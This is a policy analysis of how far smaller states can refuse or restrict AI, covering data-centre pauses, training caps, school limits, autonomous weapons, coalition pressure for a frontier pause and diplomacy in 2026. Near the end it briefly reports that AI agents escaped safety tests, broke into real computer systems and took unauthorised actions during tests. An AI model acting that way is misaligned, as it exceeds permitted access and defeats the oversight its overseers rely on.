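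For Singapore's purposes, the move to Johor was hardly leakage, because data centres had been using about 7% of Singapore's electricity and servers in Johor run on Malaysian power. In the sum, L was low, H was real and mostly domestic, and P was close to zero because the companies could go elsewhere. The pause would have achieved very little if the aim had been to reduce emissions or the amount of computing available for AI.

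Data centres kept using more electricity during Ireland's pause on new connections because centres that were already connected continued to fill up. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's statistics office. Such a pause limits growth only after existing contracts are used up, which can take years.

All three pauses were replaced by conditions rather than simply repealed. By the definitions used here, Singapore's was a pause that ended once the government had written rules it was willing to accept. Host governments also have more bargaining power over a data centre than over a service such as a chatbot, which needs no local site or grid connection.

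These pauses did not keep AI from the public, and nobody claimed they would. Microsoft estimated that about 61% of working-age people in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, the second-highest share in the world. A state can therefore keep a hosting limit for a long time even when its residents use AI widely.

### Training large models at home

No smaller state appears to have banned or capped the training of large AI models. The closest rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, impose duties once training reaches a threshold of computing power, but a developer that meets those duties may train a model of any size.

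*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions identified are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The prohibitions concern what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

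That pattern makes sense for states that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. A training ban would be very easy to keep, and a little arithmetic shows why. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. So the run needs

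10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour that costs about $140 million before anyone pays for staff, data or failed experiments. Newer chips need smaller numbers, but a country with no such cluster and no company that wants one gives up nothing by forbidding the run. G is near zero, L is near zero and nobody abroad has a reason to object. H is near zero too, so the ban survives mainly because it does nothing at home.

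Switzerland's experience suggests how low a cap on training computation could go before it did harm. In September 2025 the country's federal universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. A Swiss cap at that threshold would not have affected the project, but one at 10²⁴ would have stopped it and provoked opposition from the universities. Schwab and colleagues class France and Canada as boundary cases, because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there that fell below the frontier on estimated computing power as of July 2026. In those countries a cap already has an organised opponent with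 access to ministers.

A state that wants a cap would do best to pass it before it has a national champion in AI. Even then, the cap may not last. Once the country has a cluster and a national champion, it would have something to gain from lifting the cap, and an ordinary law would come under pressure that did not exist when it passed.

### Use by the whole public

People who say that a small country cannot refuse AI usually mean that it cannot ban all public use, and they are probably right about that. Existing restrictions are all narrower. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. Three Southeast Asian countries blocked Grok for less than a month, with the aim of changing the product. China restricts American AI services but has its own.

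South Korea chose a milder restriction. In February 2025 its privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from Korean app stores, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed in late April after the company changed how it handled personal data. Because the regulator tried to stop only new installations, it had almost nothing to enforce.

A total ban on AI is hard to enforce when many people already use it. As with smuggled seed, a ban deters people only while fewer than K × F ÷ b of them are breaking it, where K is the number of people the state can prosecute in a year, F is the fine, and b is the yearly value of breaking the ban to each person. Microsoft estimated that about 46% of working-age people in Norway, or roughly 1.7 million, used AI in late 2025. Suppose Norway could prosecute 500 people a year and fine each $1,000, and that AI is worth $240 a year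 to a user, the price of a $20 monthly subscription. The ban would deter people only if fewer than about 2,100 were breaking it, and about 800 times that many already use AI.

So a government would have to act against suppliers and leave users alone. That works against a company with an office or paying customers in the country, but not against a downloaded model. People can also get around a block on a hosted service, as they did with ChatGPT in China. P would also be at its highest, because a total ban would shut out American services by name or in effect, and that is the hardest kind of restriction to defend under Washington's recent trade agreements.

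A smaller state has a better chance of keeping limits that apply only to some users or some features. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or lover, to keep sexual and self-harm content from children. Adults lose almost nothing by this, and parents want it. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy writer Anton Leicht, who similarly argues that states without a frontier developer can achieve most by governing how AI is deployed. Schwab and colleagues think such states could also close some gaps in their rules for developers.

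### Autonomous weapons

Smaller states have campaigned hardest against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Austria has led the UN General Assembly resolutions on them and hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024. Costa Rica hosted a Latin American and Caribbean meeting in February 2023 at which 33 governments called for a binding treaty.

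They have renounced much less for themselves. Belgium's lower house asked in July 2018 that the country's armed forces never use "killer robots", but its resolution was a request to the government, not a law. No smaller state appears to have a binding national ban. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, so it has nothing to renounce. Austria is neutral and borders only NATO members plus Switzerland and Liechtenstein, so it can consider itself very unlikely to need such weapons.

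Threatened states have not all voted the same way on autonomous weapons. In November 2023, a UN committee passed the first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5. India, Israel, Türkiye, Iran and Saudi Arabia, which all have hostile neighbours or wars close by, were among the states that voted against or abstained. Finland and South Korea, which each have a dangerous neighbour, voted in favour, but this committed them to little, because the resolution was not binding and mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. What a threatened state builds is better evidence of how it sees these weapons. Estonia, which borders Russia, is home to Milrem Robotics, a maker of military ground robots that can carry weapons.

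Pakistan has fought several wars with India, yet in 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It is the hardest case to reconcile with a simple link between threat and reluctance to support a ban. It has good reason to want one because India has more money and engineers to put into autonomous weapons, and a treaty would bind both countries. So a nearby enemy can make a state more eager for a ban that covers everyone and less willing to give up the weapon alone. Five states bordering Russia or its ally Belarus left the landmine treaty, which did not bind Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers did not join would probably put those states in the same position.

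### The restrictions side by side

The table lists the terms of the sum for each restriction. "Observed" means a real case or survey supports the entry, and "inferred" means it follows from the reasoning above or from cases about other technologies.

| Restriction | Leakage | Gain forgone | Likely outside penalty | Who at home wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' use in primary schools | Low on school accounts, high at home (inferred) | Unproven for young children (observed) | None (inferred) | All parties in Norway's parliament, some teachers (observed) |
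| One foreign model on official devices | Low for the app, unknown for products built on it (inferred) | Small while rivals are available (inferred) | Protest from the supplier's government (observed) | Security agencies (observed) |
| New data centres | Low for local harms, though building moves abroad (observed) | Investment and tax, few permanent jobs (inferred) | None in three cases (observed) | Grid operators and energy regulators (observed) |
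| Training above a high limit | Near zero where nobody has a cluster (inferred) | Near zero, until a domestic developer appears (inferred) | Small (inferred) | No organised group (inferred) |
| All use by the public | High (observed in China) | About 1% of working time on old figures, and rising (inferred) | Large if it shuts out American services (inferred) | No organised majority (inferred) |
| Autonomous weapons in the state's own forces | Low, because the state is the only user (inferred) | Small in safe regions, large near an enemy (inferred) | Small, except from an ally that wants shared equipment (inferred) | Disarmament campaigners (observed) |

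The restriction in the fourth row would pass any test of durability. The one in the fifth would fail most of them, though it would change more inside the country. Restrictions in schools and on official devices are the most useful middle ground, because the state already runs the schools and manages the devices.

### Whether growing benefits make AI a different case

A sceptic could still object that the comparison with seeds and ships is misleading because AI improves every year, whereas insect-resistant maize was worth about as much to a farmer in its tenth year as in its first. A state that loses little by restricting AI in 2026 may lose too much by 2030 to keep the restriction.

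AI use is growing fast. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. In Denmark the share rose from about 28% to 42%. These figures come from large official surveys, and the growth is beyond doubt. But a firm counts as a user if it has adopted even one tool, so the figures do not measure how much work AI does. Microsoft's estimates for whole populations are weaker because they come from data on its own products, adjusted for use it cannot observe.

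Evidence on what users gain is older and more modest. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked their answers to official pay and employment records. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Two years after chatbots arrived, the researchers could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than about 2%. The study is one of the strongest available for a small country because it uses records of actual pay and does not rely only on workers' memories. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks alone, so 3% is better read as a minimum. If 46% of Norwegian workers saved that much, the country would save about 1.4% of its working time. This assumes that workers use AI at the same rate as working-age people overall.

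To see how much growth matters, suppose that the harm avoided stays fixed, that the gain starts at G₀ and rises by a fraction g each year, and that everything else in the sum is negligible. The restriction fails after

t = ln(H ÷ G₀) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. With H = 100, G₀ = 20 and g = 30%, t is about six years. If G₀ is only 2, it is about fifteen. And if H grows too, say by 10% a year because better AI also makes better fakes and does more of a pupil's thinking, the first case lasts between nine and ten years. The objection is therefore right about direction, but small restrictions have a long time to run before it bites.

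The effect of better AI also depends on whose gain G measures. Better AI raises G for the whole public and for a ministry that bans every model. When a ban covers only one supplier's model, G depends on the gap between that model and the best permitted one, which need not widen if all of them improve together. In schools, the effect on G is less clear, because a more capable chatbot could be a better tutor but could also be better at doing students' homework for them.

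Data centres best support the sceptic's case. Singapore and Ireland both began allowing new ones again, with conditions, as demand for computing grew, and each country would have given up more every year by continuing to refuse them.

G can also rise for a reason that has little to do with how good AI is. Suppliers are building AI into products that people already depend on, so refusing the AI can mean giving up the product. Digi.no, citing the New York Times, reported that a school can remove the AI tools from its pupils' Google accounts only if it also gives up Google Search. Several of the principals Marti and colleagues interviewed already thought it unrealistic to opt out of AI over time. For a small state, the right to buy the version without AI may be more useful than a ban, and a country whose schools buy together is more likely to get it than a single municipality.

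## What a pause by smaller states can do to AI development elsewhere

Jonas Gahr Støre announced Norway's school recommendations in June 2026, and that September he headed the list of leaders who called for tighter control of frontier AI everywhere. Norwegian schools can follow the recommendations whatever other countries do, but the call for tighter control will have an effect only if companies in the United States and China change what they build, and Norway has no authority over them.

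### Why abstaining does not slow frontier AI

People who want to slow frontier AI worldwide mostly fear that it will escape human control, help somebody make a biological weapon or set off a war between great powers. A country can suffer all of these without using any AI itself. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the same is true of jobs and crime, because AI can disrupt a country merely by reaching its rivals. The harm that one small state avoids by refusing AI, H, is therefore close to zero. Italy's vote against nuclear power likewise did nothing about reactors across the border.

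Abstaining reduces some risks. If a country keeps AI agents out of its power grid, a faulty agent cannot bring the grid down. But a country that also refuses to use AI to defend its computers may become easier to attack.

An abstaining state also reduces developers' revenue, which should slow them slightly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper that models AI progress and international agreements, assumes that quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the speed of progress. If Norway accounted for 0.5% of developers' sales and stopped buying, and developers cut their research computing by the same 0.5%, progress would slow by about 0.25%. A milestone four years away would then arrive less than four days late. This overstates the delay, because investors pay for much of the research.

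### The case for a joint pause

Smaller states acting together might slow AI development elsewhere, though one alone cannot. For this to work, they must hold things developers need, be able to withhold them together until the developers pause, and be able to bear the penalties. The developers must also respond by slowing down rather than going elsewhere.

#### What developers need from smaller states

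| Asset | Main holders among smaller states | How soon withholding it would hurt | How easily developers could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Rich economies, above all in Europe and East Asia | Within months | Partly, by selling more elsewhere |
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | After years, because existing factories keep working | Not for many years |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Within months | With great difficulty |
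| Sites for data centres | Many | Slowly | Easily |
| Legitimacy | Any state, especially in large groups | Unclear | Unclear |

The best evidence that smaller states could slow AI development elsewhere comes from the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest manufacturer of chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. The MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and chip-making equipment. If the United States needs these states to slow China, they could in principle slow the United States too.

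In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. If the supply of new chips stopped completely, a year later a developer would have only a quarter of the computing power it had expected, and its research would run at about half the expected speed. That would be a large slowdown but not a pause. Stopping only the supply of chipmaking machines would take far longer to have an effect.

But the United States also has some control over ASML's machines. Brookings, an American think tank, points out that American export rules cover some chip-making equipment produced abroad, and ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. The US government could therefore disrupt ASML's production if the Dutch government tried to use the company against American developers.

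Smaller states' other assets, data-centre sites and international legitimacy, are weaker. When Singapore paused data centres, many went to Johor instead, and the largest training clusters are mostly in the United States. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, were going to the UN to ask for oversight. They may value international approval, or they may want rules that bind their competitors too. Either way, developers can keep training models until someone makes those rules.

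#### Whether the states would act together

Governments have jointly withheld chip technology before. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to stop ASML and Japanese companies such as Nikon from selling their most advanced equipment to China, according to International Intrigue's *The Netherlands and Japan join the US to curb semiconductor tech sales*. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* noted that the Dutch government might never publish some changes to its export controls, such as a switch from judging licence applications case by case to refusing them by default. But the Netherlands and Japan were acting with the United States, which protects them, and a pause would require them to withhold equipment from it.

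Many of the same states have since joined Pax Silica, an American grouping that coordinates the supply of chips and the materials for them. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026, Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* described a draft American letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Governments under pressure to choose between two camps will find it hard to form a third. There is still some disagreement within the American camp, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported a quarrel over its expansion in November.

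States can also use the same leverage for goals other than a pause. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers (advanced economies without a frontier developer) to exploit the United States' need for their help to beat China. A state that trades its chipmaking machines for guaranteed access to frontier models cannot easily use them again to demand a pause.

#### Whether they could bear the penalties

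The United States can cut off AI as well as trade. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Dutch users had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. A similar cutoff would do little to punish a state that wanted no AI, but it could hurt a coalition that asked developers to pause work on new models, because its members would normally want to keep using the existing ones.

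Taiwan and South Korea would face a worse penalty for pausing than New Zealand did for its ship ban, because both rely on American military support against a hostile neighbour. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to deepen that dependence.

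Whether a government can bear a penalty also depends on how much it values a pause. Suppose penalties cost a member 2% of national income a year for three years, or 6% of one year's income, and a successful pause would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by five percentage points. If a government values what the catastrophe would destroy at 50 years of national income, a successful pause is worth 2.5 years' income to it on average. Joining is then worthwhile if its membership raises the pause's chance of success by more than 2.4 percentage points. A minister who looks only four years ahead would value a successful pause at 0.2 years' income, so membership would have to raise the chance of success by more than 30 points. The Netherlands might be important enough to raise it that much, but few other states would be.

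#### Whether developers would slow down

Developers could respond to a coalition's demand by leaving its market or selling a different product there. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether the EU's AI rules affect what developers do elsewhere. Some researchers argue that they need not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents it supplies in each market. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere.

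A company cannot stop training a model for Europe while it keeps training the same model for America, so a demand for a pause would take effect worldwide if it succeeded. But a pause would also cost the developer far more than extra paperwork, which makes the developer more likely to refuse.

A successful pause could even do harm if it slowed only some developers. A boycott by rich democracies would hurt American companies much more than Chinese ones. Gan's paper tested several ways for the leading country to slow its own developers while a follower kept racing. Two of them, a ceiling on monthly risk and a rule delaying the use of new models in research, lowered the leader's risk of catastrophe but raised the world's. They slowed the leader late, when the follower could catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. The scenario is illustrative, but a coalition would need to address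 these results.

### A thought experiment with a coalition of buyers

Imagine a developer with sales of 100. A coalition demands that it pause training, which would cost it 25% of sales, mostly because customers would move to rivals that kept improving. If the developer refuses, the coalition says it will stop buying. The developer does better by complying when

q × S > 25

where S is the share of its sales that the coalition buys, in percent, and q is the chance that the coalition carries out its threat and sticks to it.

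If sales to the coalition are worth 10 to the developer (S = 10) and complying costs 25, the developer refuses even if it is certain that the coalition means what it says. If S is 40, complying pays only if q, the probability that the coalition means what it says, is above 62.5%. Leakage raises that threshold. If a fifth of the coalition's customers would find a way to keep buying, the developer loses at most 32, and q has to be above 78%.

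Suppose the United States threatens a tariff on every member until the coalition drops its demand. The tariff would cost the developer nothing, but the threat may lower q. If the developer puts q at 80%, refusing costs it an expected 32, so it complies. If the threat lowers q to 50%, refusing costs it an expected 20, so it carries on training, even though the United States hasn't collected any duties.

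The tariff also gives members a reason to leave. Say the 40% comes from eight states that each buy 5%.

| Members left | Share of sales | Chance of holding firm above which the developer complies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 63% |
| 7 | 35% | 71% |
| 6 | 30% | 83% |
| 5 | 25% | None, since even certainty only makes it indifferent |
| 2 | 10% | None |

If the developer fully believes the threat, six members are enough, so two of the eight can leave, escape the tariff and still get the pause. Each of the remaining six then has the strongest reason to stay, because its departure would end the pause. But a coalition of six also has the smallest margin, because the developer has to be more than 83% sure of the threat. The eight could avoid shrinking to six by agreeing beforehand that the demand lapses if anyone leaves, so that any departure would end the pause. The pause would then depend on all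 eight governments staying in, through elections and tariff threats, for as long as it lasted.

The United States could also buy from the developer directly. If the developer refused, government contracts worth 15 would reduce its loss from 40 to 25, so it would no longer gain by complying.

The most important number in the example is the 25 that compliance costs the developer. Suppose 20 of it comes from customers who switch to rivals and only 5 from the delay itself. If every rival had to pause too, compliance would cost about 5, and a coalition with 10% of sales could win if the developer thought the coalition was more likely than not to hold firm. So smaller states have much more influence over a pause that covers all the leading developers than over one that singles out a company or a country. But a pause that covers them all needs the governments of the United States and China to take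 part.

### Leicht's objections

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht, makes the most sustained argument against this strategy. Leicht argues that middle powers cannot substantially influence frontier development in the United States and China, and that campaigners should stop pushing them to try. The EU's AI Act was the best attempt, but Leicht thinks Brussels is unlikely to enforce it where it becomes burdensome, because developers can call on the American government for help. EU governments have since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, although mainly for domestic reasons. Leicht also argues that rules with effects abroad work best when officials negotiate them before politicians are paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, and that AI is now too prominent for that.

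Leicht adds that the attempt does harm. American politicians can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and governments elsewhere distrust advisers who ask them to use their bargaining power for a global mission. Foreign demands for a pause might rally American voters behind American developers, much as American punishment rallied New Zealanders behind their ship ban. At the moment those voters are fairly receptive to a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all valuable work, until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

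In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht warns that a country that keeps foreign AI out deprives its companies of a useful input, then has to protect those companies too, and ends up with a sheltered economy that has little to offer the rest of the world. Life there might be comfortable by the standards of 2026, but its government would have hardly any influence.

This second argument concerns a different policy from a joint pause. A coalition could use today's models as widely as it liked while demanding that nobody train stronger ones. If the demand succeeded, there would be no accelerating frontier to fall behind. The argument applies to such a coalition only if its demand fails or Washington responds by cutting off its access.

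Leicht partly agrees with the coalition's supporters about supply chains. He accepts that countries with a strong position in chip production have "real leverage", but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". He and the supporters therefore disagree about how large the penalties would be and whether governments would accept them, and neither side has measured either of these things. Leicht also dismisses the one detailed plan for such pressure, by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, as an all-in strategy that greatly rewards any member that defects. The thought experiment partly supports that criticism, because the first members to leave lose the least.

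Leicht's own proposals are about using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht also wants them to pay for defences against AI misuse. More ambitiously, a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models, which Reed reports Leicht estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. This would add another developer to the race, which is consistent with Leicht's view in *Threading the Needle* that pausing AI is "bad policy and worse politics".

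### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted

These states would need laws that let them withhold something before they could act together. Schwab and colleagues looked in twenty jurisdictions for provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen have provisions on at least three of these, eleven have provisions on all four, and only five have more than one provision on each.

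The rules look much weaker when read closely. Few of them are binding, and three-quarters of the binding ones never define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the bodies responsible had their mandates before such models became a concern. The governments have mostly given themselves ways to monitor developers, and almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

This supports Leicht's view of what middle powers have done so far, but it is weaker evidence about what they could do. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, although neither is rich. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but can build the systems those treaties would need, such as evaluation and incident reporting. That work would not slow anybody down by itself,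 but it would make a later agreement quicker to enforce. It also involves little P, because few developers object to monitoring as strongly as they would to a halt.

### Proposals that start with the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the countries that could end the AI race themselves, and gives them the first seats on its governing council. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

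The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. States would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. At the H100 speed used earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a secret project of that size would be too slow to be practical.

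Smaller states matter to such an agreement because nearly any government or large company could afford to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. About 290 H100s could do so in 100 days, at a cost of roughly $1.4 million. The limit would also rule out projects like Switzerland's Apertus model, which took about six times as much computing.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most states to join willingly after learning the risks, with offers of security and AI infrastructure for those that hesitate and sanctions where needed. A smaller state's refusal to host training changes almost nothing today but would become essential under such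 a pause.

*The Closing Window* explains how smaller states could undermine such an agreement. A few uncooperative countries would be manageable, but enough untracked chips in their territory could make monitoring hopeless. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts, and researchers might move to places that are hard to inspect. Better methods add to the problem, and the paper cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now could then take 10²⁴ in about one to four years, so a fixed limit would soon allow models it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well.

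#### How long a verified pause stays safe

Gan examines how long two rival countries could voluntarily keep up such a pause. In the paper's scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap narrows. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so by month 24 the follower could catch up in 5.7 months by cheating.

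This matters because each side needs time to notice cheating and restart its own programme. The less time it has, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter the other from cheating. The agreement holds only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, the catch-up time falls to the limit of 6.9 months in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Voluntary cooperation holds until |
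|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides also do matching, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

All of these are shorter than the pause in a prominent plan by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the aim as stretching the transition over perhaps a decade instead of a year. A 60-month pause would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to slow the growth of computing power.

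Smaller states could help with the second of these. In Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time. By the model's logic, if that growth ran at half the speed, the limit would move from month 18.9 to at least month 38. Control over Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory chips might therefore do more to prolong a pause that the United States and China wanted than to force one on them. The exact months deserve little weight because they depend on assumed values for the risk of catastrophe, the costs of monitoring and the gap between the countries, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

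Neither agreement will achieve much if the two governments prefer to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model to show that a moratorium can be in a superpower's interest, contrary to the common view that each would gain by defecting. Gan finds the same under some conditions, but mutual racing is also a stable outcome in that model, so governments with a shared interest in a moratorium still need trust or monitoring. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should take both unilateral and joint safety measures to avoid provoking it.

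### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Governments have talked since then but have not agreed on any red lines. In July 2026, all UN members held their first dedicated meeting on governing AI, according to the EU's statement there (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

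The September statement, which the Dutch government published on the 22nd, went further. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission signed it, including those of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out its demands:

- Developers should test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them.
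- Governments should agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new body to set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The leaders justified this by saying that AI systems had escaped safety tests and broken into real computer systems. Two months earlier, the British government's AI Security Institute and two developers had published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

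None of the three demands is a pause, and the statement included no penalty for developers who ignored them. The closest it came to either was the idea of a meeting when capabilities cross a threshold. The signatories hold some of the assets in question, because they include the Netherlands, home to ASML. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the coalition lacks Japan's chip-equipment makers and the two countries that build most frontier models.

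On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not stifle its growth (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Borenstein reported that Trump compared the warnings with predictions of climate catastrophe (*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for conditions that would allow "responsible pacing" of AI.

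Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that week produced a hotline for AI emergencies but no slowdown. The economist García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that neither government intended to slow down and that the rest of the world was not part of the conversation. The article is an opinion piece, but the summit's outcome is consistent with its argument.

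Some states outside the two leading AI powers want to build AI together. According to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed at the General Assembly that countries pool money and computing power to develop open frontier models, arguing that nobody wants to be a great power's vassal. Such models would be especially hard to reconcile with a pause, because nobody could recall them once they were released.

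Poorer states want more AI as well as more control over it. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The summit's participants supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The two requests are compatible if the pools are open to inspection, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require for any pool with more than 16 H100s.

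Guterres suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The comparison with aviation is only partly encouraging for smaller states, because an airline has to meet a country's safety requirements to land there, but an AI developer can work without entering the country. Britain, which did not sign the September statement, may get the next chance to bring the two sides together. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency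 of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.
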